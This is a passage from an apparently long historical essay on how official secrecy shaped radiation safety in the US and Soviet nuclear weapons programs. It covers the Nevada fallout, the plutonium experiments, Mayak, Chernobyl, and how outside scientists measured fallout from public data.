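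Sheep ranchers had more reason than most people to doubt the assurances. In the spring of 1953, about 4,400 of some 11,700 sheep that wintered near the test site died, most of them newborn lambs. Ranchers described burns on the animals' faces and lips. Some of the first veterinarians to examine the flocks thought radiation had contributed, but in January 1954 the Commission announced it had not, and attributed the deaths to poor feed and other causes.

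The Commission's scientists had estimated that the sheep received only a few roentgens from outside their bodies, which would not have killed them. But sheep also swallow fallout that settles on the grass they eat. Harold Knapp, who had worked for the Commission, later calculated that this could have given their intestines thousands of rads. His figures make it difficult to accept that radiation played no part in the deaths, though poor feed after a hard winter on the range may have contributed.

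Stephen Brower, the county's agricultural agent, had accompanied the investigators. In 1979 he recalled a Commission official telling him that the agency could not allow a court to set a precedent making it liable for radiation damage. Brower also said that one veterinarian had been ordered to rewrite his report without mentioning radiation effects. He was recalling events from 26 years earlier, and the courts never settled the matter. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against the ranchers in 1956 decided that the government had deceived him, but an appeals court overturned that decision.

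Officials wanted to save face, but they also wanted to protect the testing program and weapons secrets. The country was at war in Korea when the Nevada site opened, and the alternative was to ship every bomb and crew to the Pacific, which was slow and expensive. Many in the Commission believed that national survival depended on quick tests and that alarm in Utah could close the site. In February 1955, Commissioner Thomas Murray told his colleagues that they must let nothing interfere with the coming tests. Some details of the fallout were also sensitive because debris can reveal how a bomb works.

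The science was also unsettled. Experts disagreed about whether a few roentgens could cause cancer or whether there was a safe threshold, and a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. An official who told people in St. George that they were in no danger may well have believed it. But the honest answer was that experts did not know, and parents who were told so could have decided for themselves whether to buy milk from somewhere else for a few weeks. For Nevada, the evidence suggests that officials withheld information mainly because they feared losing the test site and, in the case of the sheep, being held liable. Protecting bomb designs explains much less, since a foreign analyst could have learned very little about them from a dose rate at a Utah roadblock.

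### The plutonium files

The motives are clearest in the case of the eighteen hospital patients whom doctors injected with plutonium between 1945 and 1947. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the Manhattan Project's former deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of them because it contained nothing that the secrecy rules still protected. An Atomic Energy Commission declassification officer overruled him in February 1947. The officer thought the doctors had probably obtained consent, but the report did not mention it. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, he warned that publication could expose the experimenters and the government to "a devastating lawsuit".

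On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood issued a general instruction based on this worry. He wrote to the Commission official H. A. Fidler that the Commission should release no document about experiments on humans that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He wrote that staff should classify such documents as secret, and he did not mention foreign enemies.

Staff at first applied the order too broadly. Fidler noted in May that they were counting routine checks on plant workers, including those after accidents, as human experiments. This continued until another officer explained that the order covered only deliberate exposures. Documents in ACHRE's notes show that the Commission's insurance and public relations staff reviewed medical papers before release until at least April 1949. In one case the insurance branch considered whether a paper might "arouse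 some claim consciousness" among former employees, who had the most to gain from reading it.

New ethical rules that the Commission made in 1947 also had the perverse effect of keeping unethical experiments secret. Its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote that experiments on patients must offer some hope of benefit and that patients must give informed consent. The Commission would declassify older secret experiments only if they had met such conditions. The seventeen injections carried out before Wilson's first letter met neither condition, so they stayed secret. Officials at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, said in July 1947 that releasing the reports would not harm the national interest, but the Commission still refused to release them.

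In 1950 Wright Langham of Los Alamos and doctors in Rochester, New York, wrote a report on the whole series of human plutonium injections. Safety staff used their data to set widely used rules for protecting plutonium workers, but the public could not obtain the report until 1971. Until then, outside scientists could not check the evidence behind those rules.

### What the Advisory Committee concluded

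ACHRE found that early classification guidelines required staff to protect the government's "prestige" as well as national security. In 1951, a presidential order limited classification to matters of national security. Officials then used informal ways to protect the government's prestige, such as telling researchers to keep unclassified information from the press.

Some officials even used deception. In the 1950s the Commission collected human tissue to measure fallout, and used a cover story to obtain the bones of stillborn infants. ACHRE found written evidence that public relations influenced the program's secrecy. It had trouble finding any security reason in the files, and surviving participants could not easily reconstruct one.

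The committee concluded that national security had often justified keeping some secrets, and that after about 1950 officials rarely classified the existence of research on human subjects. But it criticized officials for seldom planning for the end of justified secrecy, and for often failing to keep the records that exposed people would then need.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) also judged that the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation, in a passage quoted in the American Institute of Physics summary *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). ACHRE explained that its assignment was limited to experiments and deliberate releases such as the Green Run, so this judgment does not cover the bomb tests, which released far more radioactive material.

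### The Commission's two jobs

The conflict between the Commission's two jobs, making weapons and keeping people safe from them, was clearest in Nevada. There the Commission decided when to detonate the weapons, set the limit for fallout, organized the monitoring, told residents what the readings meant and investigated the sheep deaths. When ranchers sued, government lawyers relied on the Commission's experts. If those experts had blamed fallout, the ranchers would have won and critics of the test site would have had a strong argument.

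The Commission still worked to reduce some hazards under this arrangement. In 1948 it set up a group to study gases from its plants, and the group's chairman said that no limit above zero should be considered satisfactory for the time being. By 1949 Hanford had cut its daily iodine emissions to about a thousandth of their wartime peak. Its engineers could reduce emissions without admitting anything to outsiders, whereas telling the neighbors about past emissions would have invited claims and bad publicity.

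The Army had a similar problem in Utah, where it scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum at its Dugway range between 1949 and 1952 to develop a radiological weapon. It appointed a panel of outside experts to advise on public safety, but chose Joseph Hamilton, a strong supporter of the weapon, as chairman. The panel raised serious concerns about dust, and ACHRE thought the panel had behaved responsibly on the whole. Yet Hamilton wrote that it was "imperative" to keep uranium prospectors with Geiger counters away from the contaminated ground, because public attention would be bad for the program. He later suggested a low-key announcement of the tests, but defense officials refused. A briefing paper for President Truman had called the risk negligible and warned that the public might react badly because it did not understand radiation.

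Congress broke up the Commission in 1974 and gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a separate agency, but it left the weapons plants under the agency that ran them. In 1995, ACHRE considered whether officials could again release radiation in secret. According to the AIP summary, its answer was "a qualified yes", partly because agencies often still oversaw themselves.

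## What did secrecy do to safety in the Soviet weapons complex?

American ranchers could sue the Atomic Energy Commission, and reporters could ask it for documents, though they often got misleading answers. People who lived near Soviet weapons plants could do neither, and many of the plants did not officially exist.

### Cities that were not on the map

The Soviet Union built its main weapons plants beside closed cities, which did not appear on public maps. In *Atomized urbanism*, Siddiqi (2021) argues that planners took the cities' physical isolation and evasive language from the Gulag, Stalin's prison camp system. According to the Nuclear Museum, officials named each city after a larger one nearby and added a post office box number.

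The closed city of Chelyabinsk-40 (later Chelyabinsk-65 and now Ozersk) housed the staff of Mayak, a plutonium plant in the southern Urals. Construction began in 1946. For the first eight years, residents could not leave, write letters or contact their families, who considered them missing, according to The Guardian's *The graveyard of the Earth* (2016). The historian Kate Brown writes in *The Kyshtym Explosion* that employees passed political checks and signed oaths of secrecy, and in return got better pay, housing and health care than people outside. Anyone who complained about safety therefore had a lot to lose.

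The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name was deliberately dull, ran the weapons work. It also designed power reactors, and until 1984 the state body that supervised nuclear safety was one of its divisions.

Censors kept radiation accidents out of newspapers and scientific journals. Doctors who studied people exposed by a 1957 explosion at Mayak reached their first general conclusions in 1975, but did not publish them openly until 1990.

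### The Techa River

Mayak started its first reactor in June 1948 and had made plutonium for a bomb by August 1949. Moscow then demanded more bombs in less time (Rabl 2012, *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*), and 17,245 workers received excessive doses between 1948 and 1958. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority (2008) puts the average dose at one of the chemical plants above 70 rem a year from 1949 to 1953, a couple of hundred times what most people get from natural sources. Secrecy explains little of this, since the Soviet authorities had adopted radiation safety standards in 1948 and managers disregarded them to meet their targets.

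From 1949 the plant also discharged liquid waste into the nearby Techa River. The environmental group Bellona (1997) puts the total at 76 million cubic meters, containing 2.75 million curies, and blames poor purification. About 98 percent of the radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009). In 1950 about 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream, where they used the river water for drinking and cooking.

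Officials began to prohibit use of the water in 1951 and had wells dug. Between 1953 and 1961 they moved about 7,500 people away from the upper river, but Standring and colleagues point out that these people had already received most of their radiation. Average doses in the evacuated villages ranged from 3.5 to 170 rem. Farther downstream, officials fenced off the banks near villages and banned fishing and grazing. They did not move the village of Muslyumovo, although Bellona reports that doctors had been testing its residents' blood and bone marrow since 1950.

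Villagers were ordered to stay away from the river but were given no public account of what was in it. The Soviet government did not openly confirm the releases until about 1990. A family that does not know why a river is dangerous may well keep watering its cow there, especially if the nearest well is far away.

The dumping itself came from haste and bad equipment. But because nearly all the waste entered the river within two years, a warning in the first months would have done much more good than an evacuation in 1953. A warning about radioactive water would have revealed to foreign analysts that a plutonium plant stood upstream, but officials could have dug wells in 1949 without mentioning plutonium.

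Claims about Mayak's waste remained hard to check after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russian regulators say no waste has reached the river since a dumping scandal in 2004. An environmental activist told the Associated Press that he believed the dumping continued, but that he could not prove it unless Mayak admitted it.

### How a waste tank exploded

After the worst of the dumping, Mayak stored its most radioactive waste in steel tanks set in concrete-lined trenches. Radioactive decay heats such waste, so water had to cool the tanks continuously.

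The designers had installed the cooling equipment in a way that made repairs impossible. *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident* (Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin, 1995) reports that staff shut off the faulty cooler on one tank in 1956. Plant specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would remain stable without it, and nobody restored the cooling for more than a year. Water evaporated and left a crust of nitrate and acetate salts, which a spark from a faulty instrument set off. A 2017 Russian paper quoted in Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* dates the cooling failure to September 1957 and attributes it to the temperature controls. In both accounts, the tank overheated, dried out and exploded chemically on September 29, 1957.

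Acetate burns, and hot nitrate supplies the oxygen. Kabakchi and colleagues heated samples of about a tenth of a gram and found that a mixture of four parts nitrate to one part acetate released 620 kilojoules per kilogram, compared with about 4,520 for TNT. Thirty tonnes of the dried salts would therefore have exploded with the energy of about 4.1 tonnes of TNT (30 × 620/4,520), enough to throw the contents a kilometer into the air.

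A chemist with no clearance could have done this experiment in 1956, because both salts are ordinary chemicals. But he would have needed to know what was in the tank, and that would have revealed the process Mayak used to extract plutonium. Secrecy therefore made an outside check of the specialists' calculation unlikely. It did not cause their mistake or stop them from testing a small sample themselves. Understanding Society lists secrecy among four causes of the disaster, alongside haste, indifference to the population and poor maintenance. The unrepairable cooler and the decision to do without it seem to have contributed more to the explosion itself than secrecy did.

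### After the explosion

The blast threw off a 160-ton concrete lid and released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. About 90 percent of the radioactivity fell close to the tank. The wind carried the remaining 2 million curies northeast over an area with 217 towns and villages and about 270,000 people.

The plant had no plan for a nuclear emergency, and its leaders were away. Colleagues eventually found them at the Moscow circus, Brown writes. Farmers in 87 villages kept harvesting through what they called "gray rain". The next day soldiers in protective suits told them to bury their crops, and children helped with their bare hands, often barefoot.

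Radiation monitors then measured people as well as fields. In the worst villages they recorded 400 microroentgens a second, or about 1.4 roentgens an hour. A person who stayed outdoors for a month would have received about 1,000 roentgens, several times a fatal dose. The waste was about a year old, so its radiation faded much more slowly than that of fresh bomb fallout.

Soldiers moved about 1,100 people out of the three nearest villages within 7 to 14 days. Another 2,280 people waited about 250 days to be moved, and some 8,300 more waited 330 to 670 days. Cost was one reason for the delay, since the state had to build new homes for everyone it moved. Meanwhile, inspectors checked food and destroyed some of it, but they had no contamination limits until May 1958. Only one laboratory in the two nearest provinces could measure radioactivity in food, and it belonged to Mayak.

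The regional press suggested that the strange colors in the sky were polar lights. Rabl found that officials gave no public explanation for the evacuations or for the orders to destroy crops and livestock. Gulchara Ismagilova, who lived in one of the villages, recalled in Freezerbox's *Inside the Zone* that villagers learned only that the crops "had been poisoned". This secrecy worked against the government's own safety measures. Police guarded the closed zone, but people kept using part of its land because they had too little clean pasture and nobody had officially told them about the contamination.

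People inside the closed city fared better. Guards at the gates turned away contaminated vehicles. About 3,000 employees quit in the following months, and managers spent 11 million rubles persuading the rest that the city was safe. Some of those who had left asked to come back after seeing the empty shops outside.

The accident seems to have done less long-term damage than one might expect. Researchers who followed about 21,400 exposed people attributed 27 of their 1,426 cancers to it. Soviet scientists set up a research station in the contaminated area, and Brown notes that their work on growing safe food was valuable after Chernobyl. Doctors and scientists within the system therefore learned a lot from the explosion, but it taught nothing for decades to engineers elsewhere who looked after similar tanks. The Soviet Union first admitted the explosion in June 1989, according to the Los Angeles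 Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, although the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had written about it in 1976 and the CIA had known about it for longer.

### The brucellosis clinic

In August 1956, fallout from a Soviet nuclear weapons test near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, reached the city of Ust-Kamenogorsk and made people ill. Futurism's *Chernobyl's Legacy* reports that military doctors found three cases of acute radiation sickness, but also that 638 people went to the hospital with radiation poisoning. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and staff later destroyed many of the records.

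The next year the military opened a clinic in Semipalatinsk called Anti-Brucellosis Dispensary No. 4 (Kassenova 2009). Brucellosis is a bacterial disease that people catch from farm animals. Fairewinds' *The Nuclear Sins of the Soviet Union Live on in Kazakhstan* says the army chose the name to hide the clinic's purpose, which was to treat people exposed to fallout and collect data on them. The clinic eventually kept a register of 100,000 people and their children. The Hanford biologist who posed as a livestock expert had used a similar disguise, but only for a tour of local farms.

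A group of Kazakh doctors tried to study the problem independently. Inkstick's *A Lesson in Courage From Kazakhstan* recounts that Bahiya Atchabarov, who headed a medical institute in Almaty, asked in 1957 to lead an expedition to the region. His team found a pattern of illness and suspected that radiation was the cause. The authorities blamed brucellosis and a lack of vitamins. In 1959 they dismissed the team and banned Atchabarov from the area.

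The official diagnosis was plausible because many herders did catch brucellosis. To tell the two causes apart, a doctor would have needed to know how much fallout had reached each village, and the military kept those figures secret. Even doctors who had examined the patients therefore could not easily refute its denials.

### A reactor that sped up when it should have stopped

So far the people kept in the dark were mostly outside the fence. At Chernobyl, in Ukraine, they included the operators of the reactor.

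Chernobyl's RBMK reactors grew out of the graphite reactors that made Soviet plutonium. The weapons ministry was responsible for their design, while a separate Ministry of Power ran the plant. On April 26, 1986, the plant's fourth reactor exploded during a test. The main technical account of what the plant's staff knew is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers. It reprints a 1991 investigation by a Soviet commission.

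Water slowed the neutrons in the uranium tanks at Oak Ridge. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and the cooling water mainly absorbs them. If the water boils away, fewer neutrons are lost and the reaction can speed up, which boils more water.

Operators controlled the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. A length of graphite hung below each rod, so that when operators pulled the rod up, graphite took its place instead of water. When a rod was all the way up, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. In an emergency shutdown, the rod moved down and its graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there could grow faster for a few seconds. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

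The danger depended on how many rods were already partly in the core, which engineers expressed as a margin counted in rods. Calculations after the accident showed that a shutdown quickly slowed the reaction when the margin was about 30 rods, but had only a weak effect in the first six seconds when it was 15. When the margin was 7, the shutdown sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

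An RBMK reactor near Leningrad had an accident on November 30, 1975, and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But the weapons ministry set up a commission, which in 1976 recommended work on the shutdown system and on what happens when water turns to steam, so its members evidently suspected the design. The 1991 investigators concluded that those in charge of running RBMK plants never learned the accident's real causes.

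The accident did lead to a new rule. According to Nuclear Engineering International, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue below a margin of 26 rods, and had to shut down below 15. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was there to help them keep the power even across the core. They did not know that a low margin could make the reactor unstable or cause the shutdown system to increase power instead of reducing it. The colonel at Oak Ridge had likewise wanted to give Feynman's listeners a rule without explaining the danger behind it.

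The second warning spread more widely. In late 1983 engineers measured the rods' effect directly while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania. Others measured it during the startup of Chernobyl's fourth reactor. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but the IAEA advisers found that he never made them. The plants did not adopt the limits he recommended on pulling rods out, and many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Secrecy doesn't explain this failure well, because the people who could have acted had the information but didn't explain to the operators in the control room what it meant.

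On the night of the accident, the operators could not raise the power to the level the test required, so they went ahead at a much lower one, with nearly all the rods withdrawn. The control room had no convenient display of the margin, and the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. Seconds after the operators ordered a shutdown, the power surged. The advisers think the rods probably contributed decisively, though they say nobody may ever know for certain. They also criticize the operators for changing the test on the spot, which was reckless even by the rules the operators knew.

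### The account given in Vienna

Four months later, Soviet experts explained the accident at an international meeting in Vienna. They blamed an unlikely series of violations by the operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods, although reports to the Soviet government had identified design defects by early June. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and relied on it in their first report.

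Some of the reported violations turned out not to be violations. For example, the Soviet experts had said that the rules forbade running the reactor at low power for long, but no such rule existed.

Some Western analysts could not reproduce the published power surge in their calculations from the data they had received, so they looked for another mechanism and proposed the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. The advisers later wrote that their first report would "certainly" have been different if they had known about it. Although they were independent experts and free to publish, they depended on the designers' side for the facts.

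### What an independent regulator might have changed

Secrecy was one of several problems with the RBMK reactor. Planners chose it for Chernobyl because the equipment was available, although their own comparison had rated it the worst of three options on engineering and cost. Until shortly before the accident, Soviet computers were too outdated to model such a large core properly.

Soviet nuclear regulation was weak. The rules required designers to list every way in which a plant departed from the safety standards. The designers of Chernobyl's fourth reactor listed none, although the 1991 commission found many. The nuclear safety committee approved their safety report in 1975, when the committee was still part of the ministry that had designed the reactor. It was separated from the ministry in 1984, too late to affect the design, and the advisers found that regulators still could not resist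 pressure for production.

The IAEA advisers are confident that independent review would have exposed the defects, and they may be right, but engineers inside the system had already found the most important one. A regulator with real authority could have ordered every plant to keep more rods partly in the core, as the startup teams had proposed in 1983. Soviet engineers announced that measure and most of the other main fixes less than six weeks after the accident.

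## How did outside scientists work out the fallout hazard from public data?

Fallout from bomb tests drifted away from the test site and landed on roofs, rivers and ships, where anyone with a Geiger counter could measure it. From a few readings, scientists outside the weapons programs could sometimes work out what had exploded, how large a dose people had received and how far the danger extended, though they usually also needed some official facts, such as the date or size of the explosion. Western analysts had less data after Chernobyl and had to rely on the figures that Soviet officials chose to give them.

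### Spots on X-ray film

Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Eastman Kodak found spots on unused X-ray film. Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist, traced them to the strawboard packaging. Kodak had faced a similar problem before. According to ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)*, cardboard made from recycled materials sometimes contained traces of radium, so the company had arranged for a mill in Indiana to use carefully selected raw materials.

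Webb found that the radioactive spots on the strawboard matched cerium-141, which forms when uranium or plutonium splits. The spots gave off only beta particles, whereas radium, the source of earlier contamination, gives off alpha particles. Their radioactivity fell by half in about 30 days, and chemical tests placed the material among the rare earth elements. The mill had made the board on August 6, three weeks after the Trinity test. By then about five-sixths of the test's iodine-131 had decayed, but nearly two-thirds of its cerium-141 remained. Webb concluded that the wind had probably carried the cerium from New Mexico, and that the mill had taken it in with water from the Wabash River.

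Webb could do the chemistry without any secret data, but he needed to know that a bomb had exploded in New Mexico, which the government announced only after Hiroshima. ORAU explains that he waited until 1949 to publish because he recognized that his findings were sensitive. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos was learning about its own fallout from Webb's film company, as a consultant there had written to him in 1947 to ask for details.

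### Warnings for film makers

In January 1951, days after the first Nevada test, snow at Kodak's headquarters in Rochester, New York, gave radiation readings 25 times normal. The Atomic Energy Commission told Kodak there was little reason to worry, according to a Popular Mechanics article quoted on the blog Isegoria. After Kodak complained and threatened to sue, the Commission agreed to tell the company about future tests and where to expect fallout, according to the Deseret News article *Film manufacturers told of 50s fallout while public was not*, which draws on research by Pat Ortmeyer and Arjun Makhijani. The Commission later warned the whole film industry but gave no similar warning to milk producers or their customers.

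*Cooperation with the Photographic Industry* (Eisenbud, 1954), a Commission memo on the arrangement, reported that Kodak put its measurable losses from the tests at $276,701 since the beginning of 1951. During the 1953 tests, staff at Merril Eisenbud's New York laboratory spoke to the industry's trade association daily for several days after each explosion, passing on the predicted path of the cloud and the places where rain might bring down fallout. The industry also had a technical committee whose members, including Webb, held clearances and could receive secret information.

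The service was much worse in the spring of 1954, when the Commission was testing in the Pacific. Warnings usually came after contamination had begun. The Commission expected the tests to last until the end of June, and one company could not wait that long, so it made photographic paper during the tests. It would have waited if it had known that the tests would end within a week. Eisenbud thought Webb must have read in the newspapers that the tests were over before the Commission's confidential forecast reached him.

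The dates of future tests were militarily sensitive, but a forecast of where a cloud would drift after an announced explosion revealed little. A dairy farmer with that forecast could have kept his cows indoors on stored hay for a few weeks. Kodak got the forecasts because it had instruments, lawyers and a financial loss it could quantify, all of which most families lacked.

### Radioactive rain in Troy

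On April 27, 1953, after a night of heavy rain, Herbert Clark and his radiochemistry students at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, found every Geiger counter in their laboratory reading far above normal. They carried instruments around the campus, and Clark telephoned John Harley, a colleague at Eisenbud's laboratory. *Troy incident inspires new group* (2008), a blog post, puts the gamma radiation on the ground at 10 to 500 times normal. A local columnist quoted in Clark's obituary, News & Review's *Atomic scientist dead*, described laboratory readings only about three times normal. Both could be right, since rain collects in some spots and a building blocks much of the radiation.

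Clark's group could match the rain to an explosion because the Commission announced its Nevada tests. A 43-kiloton bomb called Simon had gone off on April 25, and its cloud traveled some 2,300 miles in about 36 hours before it met a violent thunderstorm over Troy. Scientists at the Commission had expected the radioactive material in such clouds to stay high in the atmosphere for years. Clark's findings showed that a storm could bring it down on a distant city within two days.

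The Atomic Energy Commission also had its own estimate. According to the minutes of *Meeting No. 862* (1953), its medical director, John Bugher, told the commissioners that people in Troy might eventually receive up to 2 roentgens, which is several years' worth of natural radiation. He considered this well below the permissible limit. One commissioner asked staff to check that their monitoring stations would not miss such a small area of heavy fallout. Bugher said a press release might be advisable, and the chairman wanted any release to emphasize what the fallout meant for people in the affected areas.

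Clark published his measurements in the journal *Science* in 1954, and the Commission later gave him research grants, so he does not seem to have suffered for speaking out. But he measured rain and tap water, which did not show how much iodine-131 children were drinking in milk. A 1966 Commission study, described by the Deseret News, estimated that infants in nearby Albany had received 15 rads to the thyroid. IEER, the research institute where Ortmeyer and Makhijani worked, notes that rain produced similar hot spots across the country.

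### Ash on the Lucky Dragon

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, saw a red light in the west. About three hours later, white ash began to fall on them and kept falling for about four and a half hours, according to Kumatori, a doctor who later summarized 25 years of research on the crew. The 23 men then spent two weeks sailing home on the contaminated boat.

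Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka, examined some of their catch. Distillations, a magazine about the history of science, reports that a normal fish gives 20 or 30 counts a minute on a Geiger counter. The boat's tuna gave as many as 2,000, and one reading reached 60,000. Nishiwaki took an overnight train to the boat's home port, Yaizu, and found that the boat and the men were also highly radioactive. He collected some of the ash and asked the Commission for help.

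American officials would not tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained, so chemists in Tokyo separated it into its elements themselves. The physicist Joseph Rotblat later used such analyses to infer the type of bomb. Other scientists measured radiation around the boat, asked where each man had worked and slept, and estimated that the crew had received very roughly 200 to 600 rads from outside their bodies, enough to kill some people. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American officials blamed hepatitis from blood transfusions, while many Japanese doctors blamed radiation.

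### Working backward from one reading

Scientists can estimate a dose received two weeks earlier with the same *t*^(−1.2) rule that gives the rough dose for St. George. In *Radioactive Fallout through September 1955*, Eisenbud and Harley (1956) applied the rule to fallout samples from around the world. They first had to know each sample's age.

Suppose that someone measures 0.1 roentgen an hour on a boat's deck 14 days, or 336 hours, after an explosion. This reading is only an illustration and does not come from the Lucky Dragon. The rate one hour after the explosion would have been

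0.1 × 336^1.2 ≈ 108 roentgens an hour.

The boat was not contaminated at that point, so nobody on it received this rate. If the ash arrived at hour 3 and a man stayed on deck until day 14, his total exposure would be

5 × 108 × (3^(−0.2) − 336^(−0.2)) ≈ 265 roentgens.

A reading that looks modest at the dock can therefore mean the crew received a dangerous dose at sea. They would have received more than half of that dose by the end of the first day, so washing the deck thoroughly within a few hours would have helped far more than anything a doctor could do in port.

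The rule is only an approximation for a mixture of hundreds of substances. It works reasonably well for some months, but a hydrogen bomb can add substances that decay differently. If the exponent were 1.3 instead of 1.2, the same reading would imply about 350 roentgens. The calculation also assumes that all the ash landed at once and stayed put. If waves washed some of it overboard, the early dose calculated from the late reading would be too low. A man who slept below deck would have received less than the formula implies. The formula doesn't count ash that he swallowed or that burned his skin.

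Weather also complicates fallout measurements on land. Dunning, a Commission scientist, published measurements taken over nearly a year on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll that the same fallout had reached. No rain fell there for about two weeks, so the early readings came closer to showing radioactive decay alone.

### How large was the danger zone?

The contamination of one boat, the Lucky Dragon, also helped outsiders judge how large an area was at risk. If men some 80 or 90 miles from the explosion had received a possibly fatal dose, fallout could kill people far beyond the reach of the blast. Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later wrote a book about the boat, made this argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1954. He warned that fallout from one such bomb could endanger people across thousands of square miles.

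He needed to know the bomb's yield, which the Commission had not announced, but newspapers had published estimates. *Experiment in annihilation*, a 1954 essay, cites a newspaper column that put the yield at about 14 megatons, when the bomb's designers had expected four to six. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

Officials first played down the danger. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, said on March 31 that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone around Bikini, but Japanese investigators placed it just outside. Strauss also suggested that chemicals in the coral ash, rather than radiation, had caused the men's skin injuries. The Commission said that ocean currents would make any radioactivity harmless within a few miles, so Japanese scientists sent a survey ship to check. It detected radioactivity in seawater and plankton hundreds of miles from Bikini. In 1955 an American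 survey found traces across much of the western Pacific, though at low levels.

On February 15, 1955, almost a year after the explosion, the Commission acknowledged that fallout had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that survival might have depended on evacuation or shelter. Lapp had been right about the scale of the danger, but only officials had enough measurements to map it.

### The Baby Tooth Survey

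Measurements of rain showed little about what was building up in people's bodies. Strontium-90 behaves much like calcium, so children who drink contaminated milk store some of the strontium in their bones and teeth. The Commission was already measuring it in the bones of dead people. In December 1958, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, Missouri, began collecting baby teeth instead, asking parents to mail them in.

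The crown of a baby tooth forms before birth and during the first year of life, and takes up little calcium afterward. When a child loses the tooth at six or seven, it still holds a record of what the mother and child ate and drank years earlier, and only about 15 percent of its strontium-90 has decayed. Parents filled in a card with the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived during pregnancy, and whether the baby had drunk breast milk or formula. A single tooth held too little strontium to measure reliably, so the scientists pooled teeth from children with similar histories.

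The physician Louise Reiss, who directed the survey, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. Children born in 1954 had several times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born at the start of the 1950s. The survey eventually collected about 320,000 teeth. In later analyses, the level in children born in 1963 was around fifty times that in children born in 1950.

The increase was large partly because strontium levels had started close to zero. It did not prove that strontium had made any child ill, and officials maintained that the levels were within accepted limits. The families were volunteers from one region, so the exact figures did not necessarily hold for the whole country. But the trend was hard to explain by anything except bomb tests, and parents could understand it without knowing the units of radioactivity.

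The survey probably helped win support for the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Reiss's husband, also a physician, presented its findings to a Senate committee, and her son recalled that President Kennedy had telephoned her at home. Kennedy mentioned children with "cancer in their bones" in his televised speech on the treaty. Still, the Cuban missile crisis had given the American and Soviet governments strong reasons to negotiate, and public alarm about fallout went back to the Lucky Dragon. Other scientists had also been publishing data on strontium in bones since 1957.

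Researchers still look for fallout in people's bodies. *Utah researchers peer into the nuclear testing history kept in our fingernails* (Higgins, 2026) describes a University of Utah project inspired partly by an abnormal amount of cesium in a bone fragment from a woman who grew up 130 miles from the Nevada test site. One fragment cannot show where the cesium came from or whether it harmed her. A study of many people might at least show whether those who lived downwind differ from others.

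### Plutonium in the soil near Denver

Outsiders used similar methods at Rocky Flats, a plant northwest of Denver, Colorado, that made plutonium parts for bombs. After a large fire there in May 1969, a group of local scientists asked for measurements of the soil outside the plant's fence. The plant's managers had none and declined to make any. Edward Martell, a nuclear chemist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in nearby Boulder, decided to take his own samples.

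Bomb tests had left a little plutonium in soil everywhere, so Martell and his colleague Stewart Poet had to show that Rocky Flats had added more. They collected the top centimeter of soil, where dust from the plant would have settled, and compared it with soil from farther away. In early 1970 they reported that plutonium levels at some places east of the plant were up to several hundred times those expected from bomb tests.

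Commission scientists then took their own samples and confirmed that plutonium had escaped. They dug to about 20 centimeters, which suited their aim of estimating the total amount. Martell was more worried about dust that people might breathe in. Sampling that deep mixed contaminated topsoil with cleaner soil below, which would have hidden the high concentration at the surface. Officials said the amounts posed no significant danger to Denver. Martell disagreed, and better soil data could not settle the argument because it was mostly about how harmful a small amount of plutonium is in the lungs.

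He had also guessed wrong about the main source. The fire had prompted his search, but most of the plutonium had come from leaking drums of contaminated oil that the plant had stored outdoors for years. Wind had then spread the soil beneath them. Plant staff knew about the drums. An outsider could tell from a few soil samples that plutonium had escaped, but he needed the plant's records to find out how it had escaped and therefore what to fix.

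Much of the seemingly independent review of American fallout depended on knowledge that people had gained in or near the weapons program. Martell had worked on fallout studies for the US military. Lapp had worked on the bomb, and Clark reportedly had as well. A Kodak subsidiary ran the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge during the war.

### Trinity's fallout, with better weather data

In 1945 the Manhattan Project's medical director, Stafford Warren, told Groves that staff could assess the reach of Trinity's fallout later on horseback. Nobody had a national network of monitors then. Weather historians also lacked good records of pre-1948 upper winds until March 2023, when a European weather center released an hour-by-hour reconstruction of the atmosphere going back to 1940. Blume reported in the New York Times that a group studying American fallout learned of the reconstruction only a week after its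 release.

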